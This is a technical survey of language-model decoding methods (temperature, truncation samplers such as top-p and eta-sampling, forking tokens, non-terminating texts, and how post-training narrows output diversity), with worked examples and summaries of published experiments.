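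Another approach is to train a model so that ordinary sampling from it approximates the whole-text distribution. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on text weighted by $p(y)^{(1-T)/T}$, which makes more probable texts count for more. To keep the weights stable, they based the weight at each position on only about the next eight tokens. They tested the models on analogy questions in which three of the four choices began with the same word, as in the "tap" example. Under greedy decoding, the largest model's accuracy rose from 29.0 to 31.7 percent, but the smallest model's fell from 27.5 to 23.0 percent. The fine-tuned model's text was no closer to human writing, as measured by the automatic metric MAUVE. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) also trains a model to reproduce the whole-text distribution, using samples from a teacher model.

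Talwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Their version of the post-trained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 78.4 percent of MATH500, compared with 75.4 percent at a token-level temperature of 0.25. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 41.0 percent against 35.1. With Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, the gain on MATH500 was only 1.9 points, and Power-SMC did better. Training failed with the Qwen base model because the answers became far too short.

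Whole-text temperature favors short texts, since every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose a model has a 0.01 probability of ending its answer immediately and otherwise writes 200 tokens, choosing each from two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Applying a temperature of 0.25 token by token reduces the probability of an empty answer to about $10^{-8}$. Applying it to whole texts gives the empty answer a weight of $10^{-8}$ before normalization and all the long answers together about $10^{-37}$, so the model would practically always return nothing. Samplers that fail to reach the whole-text target distribution avoid this problem, as Talwar and colleagues point out. They suggest that post-trained models are less prone to this bias because they have learned how long an answer should be.

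### The reachable set

A text is reachable if the decoder has a nonzero probability of producing it. Every text remains reachable at any temperature above zero, whereas greedy decoding leaves only one. Truncation falls between the two, since it makes a text unreachable if any one of its tokens would be cut.

The combined probability of the reachable texts under the model can be much smaller than the share that truncation keeps at each step. Top-p at 0.95 keeps at least 95 percent of the probability at every step. After two steps the reachable beginnings hold at least $0.95 \times 0.95$, or about 90 percent, and after a hundred at least $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. The table shows this combined probability for three geometric means of the share kept per step.

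| Share kept per step | Reachable after 100 tokens | Reachable after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 0.6% | about $5 \times 10^{-21}$ % |

The 0.6 percent is a lower bound, because top-p keeps at least its target probability at each step and usually more. Where one token has a probability of 0.999, for example, top-p keeps at least 99.9 percent of the probability. The more steps are nearly certain, the further a real decoder stays above the bound.

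The reachable probability is the chance that a text from unmodified sampling contains no token that the truncation rule would have cut. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can therefore estimate it by drawing texts at a temperature of 1 and checking each token against the rule. For a hundred-token text, if the rule cut 5 percent of the probability at every step, only about one text in 170 would pass.

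Unreachable texts can be more probable than reachable ones. In the example, top-p at 0.5 would keep only A and so exclude the most probable text. Top-p at 0.95 might cut a first token with a probability of 0.03 even if the rest of the text were certain. That text would have a probability of 0.03, while a reachable text of a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each would have a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Truncation applies to one token at a time, so a single improbable token can rule out an otherwise highly predictable text.

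When truncation removes texts, their probability goes to the texts that share their beginning, rather than to all the remaining texts. If top-k with $k = 5$ cuts half of A's ten endings, the probability of each remaining ending doubles from 0.06 to 0.12, while B stays at 0.40. Deleting the same five texts and rescaling all the others equally would raise B to 0.57. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a required format, has the same effect as truncation. In an example from *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), it raised the probability of an unsuitable function name from 0.20 to 57.70 percent.

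### Forking tokens

How much this matters depends on what the lost texts contain. Losing some texts may change little, because many texts give the same answer in different words. But losing a token that leads to a different answer removes that answer and every text that continues from that token.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such tokens in GPT-3.5's answers on seven tasks. They took one answer to each question and, at each position, replaced the token with each sufficiently probable alternative, had the model complete the text many times and recorded the final answers. They define a forking token as one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. In one of their illustrations, the model's answer to who is the British head of state depends on whether it has written that the current year is 2021 or 2024. They also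 found forks at punctuation marks and spaces, and at the choice between "that" and "who".

In one question from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, the most frequent outcome for the first 33 tokens was the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the distribution collapsed to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Looking only at the final words of such a text would miss this shift, because by then almost all the probability is on one answer.

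Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, repeated the analysis with many more samples on two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They generated 1.77 billion tokens for a hundred multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of completions at each position, the distribution of final answers was flat or drifted slowly along most of the text and jumped at a few forking points. Much of the fluctuation in smaller samples was sampling noise. The 2024 study had described GPT-3.5's answers as considerably more chaotic than their final confidence suggested. The newer study found less chaos, at least for these two models and for short answers to multiple-choice questions.

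These findings suggest that the 0.6 percent bound overstates how much truncation changes a model's answers. If most tokens affect only the wording, most unreachable texts have reachable counterparts with the same outcome. But *Forking Fast* tested only alternative tokens with a probability of at least 0.05, and top-p at 0.95 can cut only tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.05 or less, so practically every fork in the study would survive that setting. The study does not measure whether the less likely tokens in the tail also include forks.

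Temperature changes the probability of each branch at a fork in the text but doesn't remove any branch. If a model gives two branches probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it takes the first about 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1. This shifts the distribution of final answers if the branches lead to different answers, but affects only the style if they differ just in wording.

### Texts that never end

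If truncation removes the end token at every step, the text never stops. Suppose that at every step a model gives the end token a probability of 0.02 and ten other tokens 0.098 each. Unmodified sampling produces texts with an average length of 50 tokens, and the chance of an endless text is zero. Top-p at 0.95 keeps only the ten other tokens, because nine of them total about 0.88 and all ten total 0.98. The end token is therefore excluded at every step, and no text ever ends. Greedy decoding and top-k with $k = 10$ have the same effect.

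Welleck and colleagues established the general result in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020). They call a model consistent if it gives endless texts zero probability, and they construct a consistent model for which truncated decoding still produces endless texts. Meister and colleagues describe a different problem, in which the model's own probabilities already allow endless texts. According to Choi, Cho and Lee's *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (2022), the result covers any decoder that, at each step, keeps only some of the tokens, never drops a token more probable than one it keeps, and never lowers the probability of a kept token. Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p all qualify. The theorem shows that a consistent softmax model can produce endless texts under such a decoder, but not that any particular trained model does.

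The 2020 paper also proposed a fix that changes the model, not the decoder. It computes the end token's probability separately from those of the other tokens, using a formula that makes this probability rise at every step towards 1. Once it passes one half, the end token is the most probable token, so no decoder of this kind can remove it. Choi and colleagues object that the probability of stopping does not rise steadily in real text. "I am a boy" can be a complete sentence or the start of "I am a boy, and you are a girl", so the probability of stopping should be high after "boy" and then drop sharply if the sentence goes on.

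Choi and colleagues instead set a rising minimum on the probability of ending. This probability can go up and down, but at step $t$ it never falls below $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^t$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. They prove that this guarantees the text will end under greedy decoding, top-k, top-p and beam search. In their experiments with two older network types and GPT-2, the method effectively prevented endless texts and predicted text better than the 2020 repair.

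However, the guarantee makes long texts harder to produce. Under unmodified sampling, the chance that a text continues past $n$ tokens is at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^{n(n+1)/2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, fewer than one text in a hundred would be longer than 1,000 tokens, so a model that writes long documents would need a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

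## The view that temperature 1 without truncation shows the model's own distribution

Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation uses a model's probabilities exactly as training scored them, so it has the best claim to show the model's own distribution. For a base model, that claim rests on a mathematical property of the training loss, and for a post-trained model, it rests on how reinforcement learning collects the texts it rewards.

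### Why the training loss points to temperature 1

Suppose that after a certain context the corpus continues with token $v$ a fraction $q(v)$ of the time, and that the model gives this token a probability $p(v)$. The model's average cross-entropy loss in that context is

$$L(p) = -\sum_v q(v)\ln p(v) = -\sum_v q(v)\ln q(v) + \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the corpus at this point, and no model can change it. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is never negative, because $\ln x$ is never larger than $x - 1$:

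$$\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \;\le\; \sum_v q(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - 1\right) = \sum_v p(v) - \sum_v q(v) \;\le\; 0$$

The sums run over the tokens that occur after this context. Since $\ln x$ equals $x - 1$ only at $x = 1$, the divergence is zero only if $p(v) = q(v)$ for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

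In the earlier example, "Potter" follows a context 60 percent of the time. If "Truman" follows it the other 40 percent, a model that gives "Potter" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673, compared with 0.696 for a model that gives it 0.7 and 1.85 for one that gives it 0.99. If training instead rewarded the model with the probability it gave to the correct token, the average reward would be $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gives "Potter". This is highest at $p = 1$, so the model would learn to predict "Potter" every time.

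Changing the decoding settings moves the probabilities away from this optimum. If the model has learned 0.6 and 0.4 exactly, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31 and raises the loss to 0.692, while a temperature of 2 raises it to 0.678. A truncation rule that kept only "Potter" would have an infinite loss, because it would give "Truman" a probability of zero when "Truman" occurs 40 percent of the time. The same holds for whole texts, since by the chain rule the loss of a text is the sum of the losses of its tokens.

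However, the number 1 is a convention. If a developer divided all logits by 2 during training, sampling at temperature 2 would reproduce the probabilities fitted in training. The argument supports the temperature used in the training loss, which is 1 in ordinary training of base models.

### Base models as simulators

*Simulators* (2022), an influential essay on base models from the AI safety company Conjecture, builds on the same property. Its pseudonymous writer, janus, compares a model such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The laws specify what is likely to happen next in any situation, and the model does the same for any text. Repeatedly drawing a token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text runs the law forward. The authors and characters who appear in the text are "simulacra", which the law governs as physics governs a student taking an exam. The student's failure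 would not show a limit of physics, and janus argues that one poor answer likewise shows little about what the model could produce from another prompt.

*Simulators* connects this picture to the training loss. Because log-loss is a proper scoring rule, training pushes the model towards the probabilities of whatever process wrote the corpus, and as the model improves, its texts become harder to tell from real ones. The essay's argument is about training and has little to do with decoder settings. But to simulate the process the model has learned, a decoder has to sample from the learned probabilities, at temperature 1 and without truncation.

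*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes GPT-3 as a generator of multiverses, in which a prompt has many branching continuations. Janus's essay *Language models are multiverse generators* has a similar theme. According to the forum post *link to language models are multiverse generators*, the essay compares language models to the laws that drive the many worlds of quantum mechanics and introduces Loom, a tool for exploring a model's output.

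In this picture, unmodified sampling visits each branch in proportion to its probability. Suppose that enthusiasts write 70 percent of the replies to a certain kind of forum question and sceptics write 30 percent, and that the first word of a reply settles which kind it is. At a temperature of 1, an accurate model would write 70 enthusiastic replies in a hundred on average. At 0.5 it would write about 84, and at 2 about 60. Greedy decoding would never produce a sceptical reply. Of these settings, only a temperature of 1 directly shows how the model divides its probability between the two kinds of reply.

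The analogy with many worlds adds little here, since a chess program also explores a tree of possible continuations. The important claim is the one about proportions, which depends on how good the predictions are. In the comments on *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka disputes the essay's central thesis with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Predicting that list well would require factoring the numbers, which is a different task from imitating the person who wrote it, who presumably multiplied the primes first.

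This example also exposes an ambiguity in the idea of possible worlds. Each number on the list has exactly one correct pair of factors. A model that cannot factor large numbers minimises its loss by spreading probability over many plausible candidates, so its samples at temperature 1 will contain many different pairs. This variety reflects the model's ignorance, whereas the mixture of enthusiasts and sceptics reflects real variety among people, and the samples alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

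Other commenters defended a narrower version of the thesis. Charlie Steiner says that sampling text is the simulation, and that the essay's thesis does not depend on the network containing an internal replica of the world. Rohin Shah says that asking which real process most likely wrote the text so far, and what that process would write next, is a good first approximation, but only for base models. The argument for temperature 1 needs only this narrower version because it concerns how often texts appear, not how the network computes them.

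### Reinforcement learning and the temperature of its samples

Post-training changes what the probabilities estimate. Its usual first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers with the same log-loss, so temperature 1 remains the setting that training fits. The frequencies are now those of the examples. Reinforcement learning then replaces the loss with a reward. The developer lets the model generate texts, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring texts become more probable. The standard rule for the adjustment is

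$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y) \,\right]$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $r(y)$ is the reward of text $y$, and $\pi$, the policy, is the distribution the developer draws the texts from. If the developer samples at a temperature of 1, the policy is the model's unmodified distribution. If the developer samples at 0.6 and computes $\pi$ at 0.6 as well, training improves the distribution at 0.6, and the one at 1 changes only as a by-product.

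The difference can be large. Suppose a model is trained to make the right choice 99 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The right choice is then 99 times as likely as the wrong one. At a temperature of 1 it is only $\sqrt{99}$, or about 10, times as likely, so the model gets it right 91 percent of the time. Over twenty such choices, the chance of making no mistake falls from 82 percent to 15 percent. For this model, the temperature at which training measured its success is arguably a better setting than 1 for showing what it learned.

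Judging this view therefore requires knowing which temperature laboratories use in training, but their public documents mostly give advice on use. The clearest example is Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, which strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. Google explains that the model's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting" and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse results on complex mathematical tasks. It also tells developers moving from older models to remove any low temperature they set for repeatable outputs. This advice is what one would expect if Google sampled at 1 during reinforcement learning, but the guide does not give a training temperature. Some other vendors recommend lower values, but these are also weak evidence about training, since a low temperature may simply make answers more reliable.

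### How accurate the probabilities are

A model that fit its corpus perfectly would still reproduce the errors in it. *Simulators* points out that a model trained to be realistic has to predict people faithfully even when they are wrong. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report a case of this kind on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For every model they tried, the most frequent of sixteen sampled answers was less accurate than the greedy answer. They attribute this to the models settling confidently on the misconception that the question is designed to expose.

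A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made the match worse. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found much the same in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their large base models were well calibrated when the questions had a suitable format, while the models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated. Using the same temperature of 2.5 on all of their tests largely corrected this.

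These measurements support the view for base models but weaken it for post-trained ones, whose probabilities at temperature 1 no longer match how often their answers are right. Both studies are several years old, and their scope is narrow. Calibration is much easier when a model chooses among four lettered options than when it writes open text, where one answer can take thousands of forms and small errors at each token accumulate.

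For open text, Meister and colleagues accept that models which give high probability to unseen human writing must be good estimates of language in some respects, but they still advise against unmodified sampling. They cite a theorem from information theory that long samples almost always come from the typical set, the texts whose average information per token is close to the average for the whole process. Unmodified sampling therefore produces texts that are typical of the model, but these need not be typical of human writing where the model differs from the language. Proponents of truncation locate much of that difference in the tail of the distribution. Meister and colleagues also give evidence against the main alternative to unmodified sampling, which is to choose the single most probable output. In machine-translation experiments they cite, that output was usually an empty text, which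 nobody would regard as the model's real translation.

Surveys provide another test, because a model that simulated people in their true proportions would reproduce the correlations between their opinions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) put 193 questions from the World Values Survey to the small model phi-3 and to versions of a model fine-tuned on the writing of particular groups, taking 500 samples per question at a temperature of 0.9. Fine-tuning came closer to the human answers on individual questions, but neither fine-tuning nor telling the model which group to speak for reproduced the human correlations between questions. The temperature is unlikely to explain this failure, since 0.9 is close to 1, but phi-3 is post-trained and so a poor test of the claim about base models.

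### How post-training narrows the distribution

Post-trained models give less varied answers than the base models they come from. Karouzos and colleagues studied where post-training reduces variety in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. They drew sixteen outputs per prompt on fifteen tasks, converted each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far apart the outputs were. The Think models learned from long reasoning traces written by two other models, and the Instruct models learned from a broader mixture of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks. In the second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of better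 and worse answers.

| Model line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The answers lose variety in content more than in wording. On a story-writing task, the Think model's vocabulary was much more varied than the base model's, but the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Another model, acting as a human-like judge, rated the post-trained stories above the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, so the narrower range came with better stories.

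Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured this by comparing the variety of all outputs with that of the correct ones alone. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, 83 percent of the drop remained among correct answers. On the programming test HumanEval, less than 10 percent of the drop remained, so post-training had mostly removed wrong programs. RL-Zero kept its variety, but its versions solved 50 to 61 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 93 percent for Think.

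All of these figures come from sampling every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although Olmo 3's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 for the base model. The figures therefore reflect a fairly restrictive decoder as well as the models themselves. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation might widen or narrow the gap between base and post-trained models.

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, measured the narrowing on four versions of tic-tac-toe, where a solver can list every optimal move. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on one optimal move per position and sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, it played almost the same move every time in the positions it had trained on, even where several moves were equally good. The proper-scoring argument predicts this, because the only move shown for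 a position has a frequency of 1 in the training data. Training on all the optimal moves preserved much more variety. Sha and colleagues also calculated how varied play could be at each level of accuracy, and found that much of the lost variety was not needed for the gain in accuracy.

On this view, sampling a post-trained model at temperature 1 without truncation shows the post-trained distribution. The base model's wider distribution is no longer in the weights. Whether a higher temperature can recover it is a separate question.

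### Whether a higher temperature restores the variety

The arithmetic suggests that it cannot in general. Under the usual objective with a penalty weight of 1, post-training multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 3 by $e^3$, or about 20, before rescaling. The invented example below has three possible answers, each a single token. A has a reward of 3. B, a reasonable alternative, and C, an error, both have a reward of 0.

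| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Post-trained model, temperature 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Post-trained model, temperature 3 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Temperature never changes the ranking, so no setting can put B back in first place. At a temperature of 3, the error is already more common than in the base model, and B has regained less than half of its original share. Undoing the training exactly would require dividing each answer's probability by its reward factor. Temperature instead flattens the reward factors and the base model's probabilities together.

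The problem is worse with a full vocabulary. Suppose the favoured token has a probability of 0.998, one good alternative has 0.001, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the good alternative rises to 0.7 percent and the unsuitable tokens to a combined 27 percent. Truncating the unsuitable tokens first prevents their increase, but the good alternative still reaches only about 1 percent.

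Karouzos and colleagues conclude that users cannot restore the lost diversity when generating text. They base this on an experiment in which suppressing the Think models' written reasoning left the variety of final answers about the same. For temperature, they rely on earlier work. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), subtitled "When Temperature Fails, Change the Loss", takes the same position and proposes training with different loss functions. One of its experiments used a temperature of 0.5 for an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B because some of the text at 1.0 was degenerate, so raising the temperature further would hardly have helped that model.

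Kadavath and colleagues corrected a model's overconfidence with a temperature of 2.5, which does not contradict these results. A multiple-choice question has few options and no tail, so a model that ranks them sensibly but is too confident only needs its distribution flattened. When a model loses variety in open text, the alternatives may have fallen below thousands of unsuitable tokens, or below an answer that the base model considered less likely, and temperature does not change that ranking.

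Changing a post-trained model's weights can add variety beyond what a higher temperature gives. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts the pretrained weights back into some layers of a post-trained model and measures how many different correct answers it gives. At a temperature of 1.5, the restored versions of three models produced more varied correct answers than the unmodified post-trained models, with only minor changes in quality. The paper treats the two methods as complementary, because raising the temperature broadens sampling from a fixed distribution while restoring layers changes the distribution itself.

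## The view that truncation corrects the model's errors

The case for temperature 1 assumes that training has brought a model's probabilities close to the real frequencies. Supporters of truncation accept this, but they think most of the remaining error is in the tail, and that it damages generated text much more than its small size suggests. If they are right, cutting the tail produces text closer to the language the model learned from than unmodified sampling does.

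### How small errors accumulate

Suppose that at every step 2 percent of the model's probability goes to tokens that do not fit the context. The probability that a text of $n$ tokens contains none of them is then $0.98^n$. For 200 tokens this is 1.8 percent, so about 98 percent of such texts contain at least one bad token, and the average text contains four. With 1 percent per step, 87 percent of 200-token texts contain a bad token, and with 0.1 percent, 18 percent do.

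The same error barely raises the training loss. If a model lowers the probability of every suitable token by 2 percent and gives that probability to bad tokens, its loss rises by $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.02 nats per token. If the best possible loss were 2.5 nats per token, this model would be within 1 percent of it but would still put a bad token in nearly every long paragraph.

A bad token also harms the text that follows, because it becomes part of the context for every later token. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-gram model, an older type of language model that predicts each word from counts of which words followed the previous four in its corpus. Once the model draws a word that never followed those four, it has no counts for the new context and must fall back on crude guesses, and the text soon turns into a random string of words.

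Truncation removes good words along with bad ones, but few readers notice when a rare good word is missing, whereas one nonsensical word can spoil a paragraph.

### The experiments behind nucleus sampling

The early evidence comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced top-p. It attributes errors in sampled text to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are individually unlikely but to which the model gives too much probability in total. For each decoding method, the researchers had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. After a sentence about stranded whales, unmodified sampling produced a passage about a migration of "umidauda", apparently an invented species of bird.

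The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average information content per token. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. If a model matched the language exactly, its own samples would have the same perplexity as human text on average. The table also shows how many texts ended in a repeating loop, and a score called HUSE. A higher HUSE score means that a classifier is less able to tell human from machine text using the model's probabilities and human ratings.

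| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Unmodified sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Unmodified sampling produced text with nearly twice the perplexity of human writing. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the unlikely tokens the model sampled, each of which created a context from which it was harder to return to normal text. Top-p sampling at 0.95 came closest to human perplexity and had the best HUSE score.

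These results have weaknesses. The researchers tried many settings of each method and reported selected ones, so top-p's close match on perplexity is partly a result of tuning. The HUSE scores for top-k and top-p come from modified versions of the methods. Both initially scored nearly 0 because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, so the researchers mixed 10 percent of the original distribution back in at every step. Unmodified sampling was closest to human text on one measure, how often common and rare words occur, although it slightly overused rare words. GPT-2 Large is also a small base model by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

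### Typical sampling and the even rate of information

Meister and colleagues gave a different reason to truncate. Drawing on psycholinguistics, they hypothesize that people keep the rate of information even, because a very predictable word wastes effort and a very surprising one may confuse the listener. Models may fail to learn this habit, and typical sampling imposes it when words are chosen.

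As evidence, they took human texts from three generation tasks and computed, for each token, its information content minus the entropy of the model's distribution at that point. The differences formed a sharp peak around zero. The peak's position is weak evidence about human habits. Because entropy is an average of information content, the differences average zero whenever human text follows the model's probabilities, whether or not people spread information evenly. The sharpness of the peak is better evidence, although steps with only one plausible token also produce differences near zero.

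The experiments used GPT-2 models fine-tuned on short stories and a BART model fine-tuned to summarise news. For each task, five raters scored 200 texts per method from 1 to 5. For the stories, human text scored 4.12, unmodified sampling and top-p at 0.95 both scored 4.13, and typical sampling with a mass of 0.2 scored 4.15, each with a standard error of 0.02. For the summaries, beam search scored 4.35, typical sampling with a mass of 0.95 scored 4.32, and unmodified sampling scored 4.29, with a standard error of 0.03. Typical sampling's clearest advantage was that it rarely produced repetitive text over a wide range of settings.

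These ratings do not show that unmodified sampling needs correcting, at least for models fine-tuned on the kind of text they have to write. The temperature results deserve some caution, though, because halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 should lower perplexity sharply. Instead, perplexity barely changed on the stories (from 25.67 to 25.34) and rose on the summaries.

### Truncation as desmoothing

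Neither of these papers explains why a well-trained model would put probability on bad tokens at all. Hewitt and colleagues trace it to the training loss, which is enormous when a token appears that the model considered nearly impossible. A model cannot know exactly which tokens are impossible in each context, so it hedges by giving every token a little probability. Developers of n-gram models did the same on purpose and named it smoothing. The paper writes a language model's distribution as a mixture:

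$$p(v) = \lambda\, p^*(v) + (1 - \lambda)\, q(v)$$

Here $p^*$ is the real distribution, $q$ is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Truncation then amounts to desmoothing, an attempt to recover the tokens with nonzero probability under $p^*$.

Two rules follow from this picture. The noise gives each token only a tiny probability, so a decoder should never remove a token with substantial probability. Where the distribution is spread over many tokens, it should remove only those that are unlikely compared with the rest. Top-p breaks the first rule. In the "My name" example, top-p at 0.95 keeps only "is", dropping "was" and the possessive ending "'s". After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so the same threshold removes every other continuation.

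Eta-sampling applies both rules. It keeps a token if its probability is above a threshold $\eta$:

$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\; \sqrt{\varepsilon}\; e^{-H}\right)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution, and $e^{-H}$ is the probability of each token in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. The paper's suggested $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0009, whose square root is 0.03. The threshold stays at 0.0009 while the entropy is below 3.5 nats, the entropy of an even choice among 33 tokens. After "My name", the entropy is far below that, so any word with a probability above 0.0009 is kept. At 7 nats the threshold falls to 0.000027, which keeps the wide choice of words that can follow "The". A simpler version, epsilon-sampling, uses the fixed threshold everywhere and so removes too many words in such open contexts.

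On MAUVE, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.373 with unmodified sampling and 0.917 with top-p, while the largest GPT-2 scored 0.882 and 0.944. Eta-sampling scored about the same as top-p (0.942 for the largest model). But when raters read the opening and the last 70 tokens of long documents by GPT-2 Large and judged which ending more plausibly belonged to the opening, they chose eta-sampling 53 percent of the time and top-p 40 percent. When Hewitt and colleagues corrupted prompts by repeating a phrase, the largest model continued the repetition in 27 percent of texts under top-p and 12 percent under eta-sampling. Top-p did better on a prompt that listed countries and their capitals, where it allowed only the correct city and eta-sampling allowed others.

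The suggested threshold of 0.0009 does not fit the theory well. With the paper's illustrative value of 0.8 for $\lambda$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, nearly uniform noise could give a token a probability of at most 0.000008. The threshold is more than a hundred times higher, so it would remove many tokens that are real language under the theory. Either the noise is far from uniform, or the cutoffs that work in practice discard a good deal of real language. The samples suggest that the noise is uneven, because uniform noise produces strings of unrelated fragments, as in the 5-gram example, while GPT-2's bad samples are mostly grammatical sentences that make no sense.

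### The output layer

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the error to the network's last layer, which in GPT-2 computes 50,000 logits from only about a thousand numbers. The network therefore cannot set the logits independently, and lowering one token's logit changes others. If the last layer receives $d$ numbers per context, the model's table of log-probabilities for all tokens in all contexts has a rank of at most $d + 1$. If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, no amount of training can make the model match it. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

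A toy model from the paper has three tokens and represents each context as a single number. For the current context that number is 2.55, and each token's logit is 2.55 times the token's weight. Suppose the real probabilities are those in the third column.

| Token | Weight | Real probability | Model's best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

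No other value of the single number gives a lower loss, yet the model gives a third of its probability to A, which never occurs, and ranks it above C, which does. Top-k with $k = 2$ would therefore keep A and remove C, and no cutoff by rank or size could remove A while keeping C.

Finlayson and colleagues also prove a result about thresholds that holds whatever the source of the error. Suppose that a model never gives a token less than a share $s$ of its real probability. Because the model's probabilities add up to one, any excess on one token comes from shortfalls on the others, which total at most $1 - s$. A token with a probability above $1 - s$ must therefore have some real probability, so a threshold at that level removes every impossible token. The condition is very strict at the thresholds people use. To guarantee this at a threshold of 0.0009, the model must give every token at least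 99.91 percent of its real probability in every context. The theorem does not explain why such low thresholds work for real models.

Their own sampler, basis-aware threshold sampling, uses the output layer's structure to check each token. It rejects the token if a well-trained model could have given the same output when the true distribution excluded that token. In the toy example it rejects A and keeps B and C. Tests on the four GPT-2 models gave mixed results. At restrictive settings, adding the check to eta-sampling raised MAUVE at every size, for example from 87.1 to 89.6 (out of 100) for the largest model. With each method at its best setting, neither was consistently ahead. Raters slightly preferred the new sampler in one comparison (43 to 38 percent) and had almost no preference in another (48 to 47). A version based on top-p was significantly worse than the others. MAUVE rose as the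 researchers used more of the output layer's structure in the check, which is the best evidence that the bottleneck causes some of the errors.

### Where each explanation expects the errors

The two explanations disagree about which contexts have the worst tails. Hewitt and colleagues assume more noise where the model is confident and less where it spreads its probability widely, reasoning that a wide spread usually reflects plentiful examples. They say this is probably their "most tenuous assumption". The output-layer theory implies the opposite, because the rank limit matters only where several tokens share the probability. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that with at least two numbers per context, the limit does not prevent a model from identifying the most likely token and giving it the right probability to any precision.

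*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) provides a test by comparing the open Pythia models' predictions with counts of what followed about 84,000 contexts in their training corpus. For a fifth of these contexts, the model's distribution matched the counts almost perfectly. The models had particular trouble with contexts that are frequent in the corpus and have many possible continuations. Under Hewitt and colleagues' assumption, these contexts should be the easiest because the corpus contains many examples of them.

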